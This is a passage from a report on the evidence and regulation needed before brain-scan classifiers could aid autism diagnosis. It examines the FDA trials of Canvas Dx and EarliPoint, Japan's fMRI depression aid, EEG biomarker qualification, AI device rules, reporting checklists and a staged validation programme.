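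Whether a real clinic would see such a gain depends on why the team was unsure. The gain shrinks if the scan is wrong about the same children as the clinicians. If the team was unsure whether a child had autism or ADHD, Itahashi and colleagues' classifier would give a net benefit of only 0.025, because it flagged the two groups almost equally often.

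## Regulation and the evidence a developer would have to present

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised two aids for diagnosing autism. Canvas Dx uses questionnaires and home videos, and EarliPoint tracks where a child looks while watching a screen. Neither uses a brain scan. Their trials show how accurate the FDA required an aid to be and how its developers had to measure that accuracy.

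### The American rules for autism aids

Cognoa, the maker of Canvas Dx, had no earlier product to compare it with, so it applied through the "De Novo" route for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The authorisation in June 2021 created a new legal category of autism diagnosis aids for children, which the FDA (2022) placed in class II, the middle of its three risk classes. Later products can enter the category by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale, as EarliPoint did.

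The FDA's decision on Canvas Dx, reproduced in Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid Validation Study*, lists the requirements for devices in this category. The developer must test the device under the conditions in which people will use it, and report its sensitivity, specificity and predictive values against a reference diagnosis. It must also document the algorithm in detail, assess cybersecurity risks and show that clinicians can use the device correctly. The label must explain how the developer set the cut-offs and state that the device cannot make a diagnosis by itself. Companies can sell these devices only on prescription.

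The conditions for authorisation do not include a trial showing that children do better when clinicians use the device. A clinic can therefore learn from the authorisation how accurate the device was in its trial, but not whether buying it would improve care.

It is unclear whether a brain-scan classifier would fit this category, because the conditions describe devices that interpret a child's behavioural symptoms, which a scan does not measure. The FDA might ask for a new De Novo application and set further conditions, for example on scanner compatibility.

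### Canvas Dx

The FDA authorised Canvas Dx for children aged 18 to 72 months whose parent or clinician is concerned about their development. A parent answers a short questionnaire and uploads two home videos, which trained analysts score. A doctor answers a separate questionnaire in about ten minutes. The algorithm combines these inputs into a number between 1 and 6, and two thresholds divide the results into positive, negative and no result.

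*Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device* (Megerian, Dey and colleagues, 2022) describes the main trial, which enrolled 711 children without an autism diagnosis at 14 American sites between August 2019 and June 2020. A specialist assessed each child using the DSM-5 criteria, taking care not to reveal a conclusion, and a second specialist then reviewed a video of the assessment. If they disagreed, a third specialist reviewed the case and the majority decided. None of the specialists knew the device's result.

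Only 425 children completed both the device's inputs and the specialist assessment, partly because the pandemic closed nine of the sites. The results were:

| Canvas Dx result | Autistic (122) | Another developmental or behavioural condition (263) | Neither (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 0 |
| Negative | 1 | 42 | 14 |
| No result | 58 | 206 | 26 |

The device gave no result for 290 of the 425 children (68%). Among the other 135, its sensitivity was 98% and its specificity 79%. A positive result was right 81% of the time and a negative result 98% of the time, above the minimums of 65% and 85% that Cognoa and the FDA had agreed on. If every missing result counted as an error, sensitivity would be 52% and specificity 18%.

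All 15 false alarms were in children with another condition. Among children who got an answer, specificity was 74% (42 of 57) for those with another condition and 100% (14 of 14) for those with no condition. A developer who had tested Canvas Dx only on autistic children and healthy volunteers could have reported almost perfect accuracy. Testing a scan classifier on ABIDE makes the same easy comparison.

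The table also shows why Bayes' rule can mislead when a device often gives no result. With 29% of the children autistic, a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 79%, a positive result should have been right about 65% of the time, but it was right 81% of the time because the device gave a result for 52% of the autistic children and only 23% of the others. Autistic children therefore made up nearly half of those who got a result. A clinic needs to know how often a device gives no result in each group as well as overall.

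Cognoa has since reported data from ordinary use of its device. According to *Digital Mental Health*, a review of FDA-authorised products, the device gave a definite result in 63% of 254 cases, and 92.4% of its positive results and 97.6% of its negative results were correct. The children may have differed from those in the trial, so these figures do not show that the device improved. Resnik and colleagues explain that the device now also grades the likelihood of autism as low, moderate or high when it cannot give a definite result.

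### EarliPoint

EarliPoint shows a child videos of social scenes, and software compares the child's eye movements with those expected in autism. Its maker, EarliTec Diagnostics, tested it in a prospective trial of toddlers aged 16 to 30 months at six American sites. The reference standard was an expert clinician's diagnosis, and neither the clinicians nor the device's operators knew the other's result. Of 500 children enrolled, 475 had complete data.

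In its March 2025 summary, the FDA (2025) reports accuracy for all 475 children and separately for the 335 whose clinician was certain of the diagnosis. Subtracting one set of counts from the other gives the accuracy for the uncertain cases:

| Clinician's diagnosis | Autistic children flagged | Non-autistic children cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Certain (335 children) | 117 / 150 (78%) | 158 / 185 (85%) |
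| Uncertain (140 children) | 40 / 71 (56%) | 47 / 69 (68%) |
| All (475 children) | 157 / 221 (71%) | 205 / 254 (81%) |

EarliPoint was much less accurate when clinicians were unsure of the diagnosis, which is when they most need help. The clinicians may have been wrong in some of these cases, so some of the apparent errors may not be EarliPoint's. Even so, the result gives less reason to expect that a tool with good average accuracy will also settle difficult cases. A brain-scan developer could avoid this problem only by measuring something that stays informative when behaviour is ambiguous, and nobody has shown that a scan can do this.

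The first version was for specialist developmental centres only. In March 2025, without a new trial, the FDA allowed any qualified clinician to use it with children whose parents or clinicians had concerns.

A year later, the FDA extended the age range to 95 months, as the clearance document in Innolitics' *EarliPoint Assessment* (2026) shows. EarliTec had run a second trial in 589 children aged 31 to 95 months. EarliTec also added a "borderline" result for scores just on the non-autistic side of the cut-off, to indicate that the child needs further assessment.

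The sensitivity of 77.1% and specificity of 78.6% in older children exclude 112 children whose diagnosis was uncertain and 108 with a borderline score, so they describe 369 of the 589 children, or 63%. If a borderline score counts as negative, as it would have in the earlier version, sensitivity falls to 63.5% and specificity rises to 84.5%.

A negative result is also less informative for older children. The document gives a negative likelihood ratio of 0.18 for both age groups, but the counts in its tables give 0.33 for the older children. If 60% of a clinic's patients were autistic, an older child with a negative result would have a 33% chance of being autistic, rather than the 21% implied by the printed figure.

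These trials are a useful benchmark for brain scans. EarliPoint's accuracy looks similar to the pooled MRI figures, but like the Indiana eye-tracking results, it was measured in children with developmental concerns, which is a harder test than a comparison with healthy volunteers.

### Has any regulator authorised a brain-scan classifier for autism?

As of December 2026, no regulator appears to have authorised an MRI- or EEG-based classifier for diagnosing autism. The next candidate for US authorisation, a smartphone-based aid from the Australian company BlinkLab, does not use brain scans either. BlinkLab is testing it at ten American hospitals. The company enrolled its first child in March 2026, according to Medianet's *Perth MedTech BlinkLab (ASX:BB1) Commences Pivotal FDA Study* (2026), and planned to apply to the FDA by the end of the year.

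Regulators have accepted brain-scan software for other conditions. The FDA authorised BrainSee, which uses an ordinary MRI scan to predict whether a person with mild memory problems will develop Alzheimer's disease within five years (Fierce Biotech, *FDA clears AI that predicts Alzheimer's progression from an MRI scan*).

The closest precedent is in Japan, where the health ministry approved an aid for diagnosing depression from resting-state functional MRI on 5 March 2025. AMED, the country's medical research agency, lists it as a class II device. The developers had tested their classifier on new patients, and JST, the Japan Science and Technology Agency, reports 69.7% accuracy, 72.1% sensitivity and 66.7% specificity. At those rates, a positive result roughly doubles the odds of depression.

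Japan approves some medical software in two stages. A developer can first sell a product with a limited claim, then has to collect evidence from real use to support a stronger one. Sankei Human Learning's *Weekly News Digest* (2025) reports that the team planned to apply for the second stage from spring 2026. Mitsuo Kawato, one of its leaders, told JST that the team wants to extend the method to other psychiatric conditions. An autism version is plausible, since Kawato also worked on the 2016 Japanese autism classifier that used 16 brain connections.

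The Japanese approval shows that a regulator can accept a functional MRI classifier with modest accuracy, but the same evidence might not be enough for autism in children. Children move more in the scanner than adults, and a wrong diagnosis could affect years of their schooling and support.

### Brain measurements in drug trials

Regulators can also "qualify" a biomarker, meaning they accept it for a specified purpose in developing medicines. This differs from authorising a diagnostic device. The autism biomarker that has gone furthest in this process is the N170, an electrical response that EEG detects about 170 milliseconds after a person sees a face. It tends to be slightly slower in autistic people.

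The FDA has three stages of qualification: a letter of intent, a plan and a full package of evidence. In its *LOI Decision Letter* (2019), the agency accepted a letter of intent for the N170 from James McPartland of Yale University, who had proposed using the measure to pick out a more uniform subgroup of autistic people for drug trials. The FDA said the N170 might be useful for this, but noted that nobody had validated it for clinical use or for identifying subtypes of any condition.

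The FDA's letter included questions that any brain-scan developer would have to answer. The agency asked how a difference between group averages would become a cut-off for assigning an individual to a subgroup, whether the measurement would work with other EEG equipment, and whether the software that cleans the signal could change the result. It later accepted a second letter of intent, for an eye-tracking measure of how long people look at faces.

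Slides from the Brain & Behavior Research Foundation (2024) show that the researchers were still developing the qualification plan nearly five years after the FDA's letter. The N170 delay appeared again in their new data, and a child's measurements were fairly stable over six weeks, with an intraclass correlation of 0.66 to 0.75, where 1 means perfect repeatability. But the N170's correlation with face memory was only −0.21, so it accounted for about 4% of the variation in face memory between children.

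The European Medicines Agency has also encouraged this work, in letters to AIMS-2-TRIALS, the successor to the EU-AIMS project, but has not qualified the biomarker. In the data, a slower N170 predicted later change in only one of the three parts of a standard interview about daily social skills, the part on play and leisure. In its *Letter of support for the VABS-II Adaptive Behavior Composite (VABS-II-ABC) score* (2020), the agency doubted that researchers could rely on that one part and invited them to return with more data. AIMS-2-TRIALS later reported supportive results from more than 400 people, but said that an independent group still had to confirm them.

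If the N170 were fully qualified, drug companies could use it to choose trial participants, but a company that wanted to use it to diagnose children would still need device authorisation.

### The rules for AI devices

US law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions from medical device regulation, but not software that analyses medical images. A brain-scan classifier is therefore regulated as a device even if a clinician always makes the final decision.

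In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what developers of AI devices should submit, covering the origin of the training and test data, performance in subgroups and monitoring after sale. Separate guidance, which the agency finalised in December 2024, covers changes to the model. A developer can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes it expects to make and the tests each change must pass, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. Canvas Dx received a clearance with such a plan in April 2025, according to Innolitics (2025).

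A plan of this kind could let a developer retrain its classifier on scans from a new model of scanner, provided the new version passed a fixed test. It would not cover a scanner upgrade that a hospital made without telling the developer. The label would have to specify which scanners and software versions the classifier works with.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, puts software that provides information for diagnostic decisions in class IIa or higher. An independent inspection organisation, called a notified body, must therefore check the evidence before the software can be sold. The EU's AI Act treats AI devices that need this check as high-risk, so their makers must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep records and make human oversight possible.

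The Act, as passed in 2024, applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028, and in December 2025 it proposed reducing how far they apply directly to medical devices. Any scan-based autism aid is likely to reach the market after August 2028, so the proposed delay matters less to its developer than which duties remain.

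The United Kingdom has no separate AI law for medical devices. Great Britain accepts devices with the EU's CE mark, and will do so until June 2030 for those that meet the current EU regulation. Since June 2025, manufacturers selling there have had stricter duties to collect safety data and report serious incidents. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices, set up a national commission in September 2025 to advise on rules for AI in healthcare. The MHRA's permission would not oblige the NHS to pay for a tool, and NICE would still have to change its advice before scans became a routine part of assessment.

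### Reporting standards

Journals and reviewers use several checklists, which are not legally binding, to judge studies of medical AI. A developer who followed them would avoid many of the gaps that make brain-scan studies hard to assess.

- **TRIPOD+AI** (2024) is for studies that develop or test a prediction model. Researchers report where the data came from, how they chose the sample size, how they handled missing data and every step of building the model, along with its calibration and its performance in subgroups. A full answer would have settled whether the Plymouth team chose its 1,000 connections before or after splitting the data.
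- **STARD-AI** (2025) is for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Researchers explain how they recruited participants, how they divided the data and whether they fixed the cut-off in advance. They also account for everyone who had no result, which would include children who moved too much in the scanner.
- **PROBAST+AI** (2025) is a tool for judging a study rather than writing one up. Reviewers answer questions about the participants, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis, and then rate the risk of bias and how well the study fits the intended use. Most ABIDE studies would rate poorly on fit, because their comparison participants are healthy volunteers.
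- **DECIDE-AI** (2022) is for the first small studies in which clinicians use a tool with real patients. Researchers describe who used it, what training they had, how often they followed its advice and what errors or harms occurred.

A study can meet all of these reporting standards and still show that the classifier is not accurate enough.

### A programme of evidence

A developer could gather the evidence in five steps, with the cheapest tests first. The claims below assume that the tool helps a specialist team assess children for autism.

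| Step | What a good result would allow the developer to claim | Result that should stop the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the model | Other people can test exactly this classifier | The pipeline still beats chance when the diagnoses are shuffled |
| Validate it on existing outside data | Scans carry information about autism at new sites, so a clinical study is worthwhile | It does no better than age, sex, IQ and head movement, or flags ADHD about as often as autism |
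| Test it on consecutive referrals | It has known error rates in the patients it is for | It adds nothing to the clinicians' own judgement |
| Run a randomised trial | Using it improves care | Diagnoses are no more accurate and no faster, or wrong diagnoses increase |
| Monitor it in use | The earlier claims still hold on today's scanners | Its scores or error rates drift beyond limits set in advance |

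The developer would freeze every part of the classifier, including the rule for when it returns no result, and deposit a copy with an independent party. It would also record the pass marks for the later steps in advance. Otherwise, if the classifier had 65% sensitivity, the developer could decide afterwards that 65% was acceptable.

The external validation data should include people with ADHD and other conditions as well as healthy volunteers, all scanned on the same scanners as the autistic participants. On current evidence, several classifiers would fail this test. For example, Itahashi and colleagues' classifier flagged people with ADHD almost as often as autistic people, so it would fail as an aid for a general autism clinic. Its developers could still propose a narrower use, but they would have to test it for that use.

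Several clinics would invite every child referred to them to have a brain scan before the assessment, and the classifier's result would stay sealed until the clinical team had made its diagnosis. The Canvas Dx trial, in which two specialists judged each child and a third settled disagreements, is a good model for the reference standard. Clinicians would record how certain they were of each diagnosis. Some children would need a follow-up assessment a year or two later.

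This study would have to enrol many more children than it needs to analyse. Megerian and colleagues estimated that 26% of children would have dropped out of their trial even without the pandemic. If an MRI study lost the same share, and also lost 28.5% of the autistic children's scans to movement, only about 53% of the autistic children would have complete data. To get complete data from 200 autistic children at a clinic where 60% of referrals are autistic, the developer would have to enrol about 630 children. Supporting claims about girls or children with an intellectual disability would require a larger sample.

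Good results from a diagnostic accuracy study would be roughly the evidence the FDA accepted for Canvas Dx and EarliPoint. They would justify selling a brain-imaging classifier as a diagnostic aid with published error rates, but not advertising that it shortens waits or improves diagnosis.

One efficient design for a randomised trial is to scan every child and randomly decide whether the clinicians see the result. Any difference between the groups would then be due to the result and not to the scan or the extra attention. The main outcome could be the share of children whose first diagnosis matches a later diagnosis by a team that has not seen the scan. If seeing the result raised that share from 85% to 92%, the trial would need about 650 children for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Researchers should also record staff hours, waiting times and the number of children harmed by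 a wrong diagnosis, and calculate the net benefit using the clinic's own threshold.

A trial testing whether such a tool shortens waiting lists would have to randomise whole clinics rather than individual children, because moving one child up a clinic's queue moves another down.

After authorisation, a clinic would monitor the classifier's average score, the shares of children flagged and left without a result, and how often the final diagnosis agreed with the classifier. A change in the average score could come from the scanner or from a change in referrals, so the clinic would need other evidence to tell which.

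The clinic could scan a group of volunteers before a planned scanner upgrade and scan them again afterwards. If scores from the two scans had a correlation of 0.7, the typical error in the estimated shift with 25 volunteers would be √(2 × 0.3 / 25) = 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.28 if the clinic scanned 25 different people before and after. If the shift exceeded the limit, the clinic would stop using the scores until the developer had corrected and retested the classifier.

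### Is this too slow and too expensive?

Developers could object that the programme would take many years, while families wait, and cost more than an autism diagnostic aid is likely to earn. Models also improve quickly, so the classifier in the trial could be out of date by the time the results appeared. Regulators accepted Canvas Dx and EarliPoint without a randomised trial, so requiring one for brain-imaging tools may seem unfair.

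The early steps would take little time and stop most weak classifiers. A team with a finished model could test it on existing data in weeks. The clinical study need not take a decade. Cognoa collected its trial data in under a year despite the pandemic, and BlinkLab expected to recruit its participants in eight months, according to Campbell in *BlinkLab Commences Pivotal FDA 510(k) Validation Program with First Participant Enrolment*. Scanning 630 children for 45 minutes each would occupy one scanner for less than ten weeks at 50 hours a week, although spreading the work over several sites and preparing the children would take longer.

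Researchers could address the problem of outdated models by storing the scans and diagnoses from the consecutive referrals with an independent body, as Traut and colleagues did for their competition. Each new classifier could then go through the same test without another round of recruitment. The body would have to limit the number of attempts and regularly add data from new children, because developers would otherwise adapt their models to the stored data. Several companies and public funders could share the cost.

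The complaint about unequal treatment is partly fair. If a scan classifier did as well as EarliPoint in referred children, a regulator could reasonably allow its sale with a limited claim while the randomised trial went on, much as Japan does. But a scan takes more time and money than a questionnaire or an eye-tracking session, and fewer children can complete it, so a health service has good reason to ask for proof of benefit before paying for it.

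Testing predictions in infants would remain slow whatever the budget, because researchers have to wait until the babies are old enough for a diagnosis. If they stored the scans, they could test a better classifier on the same children without waiting for a new group to grow up.
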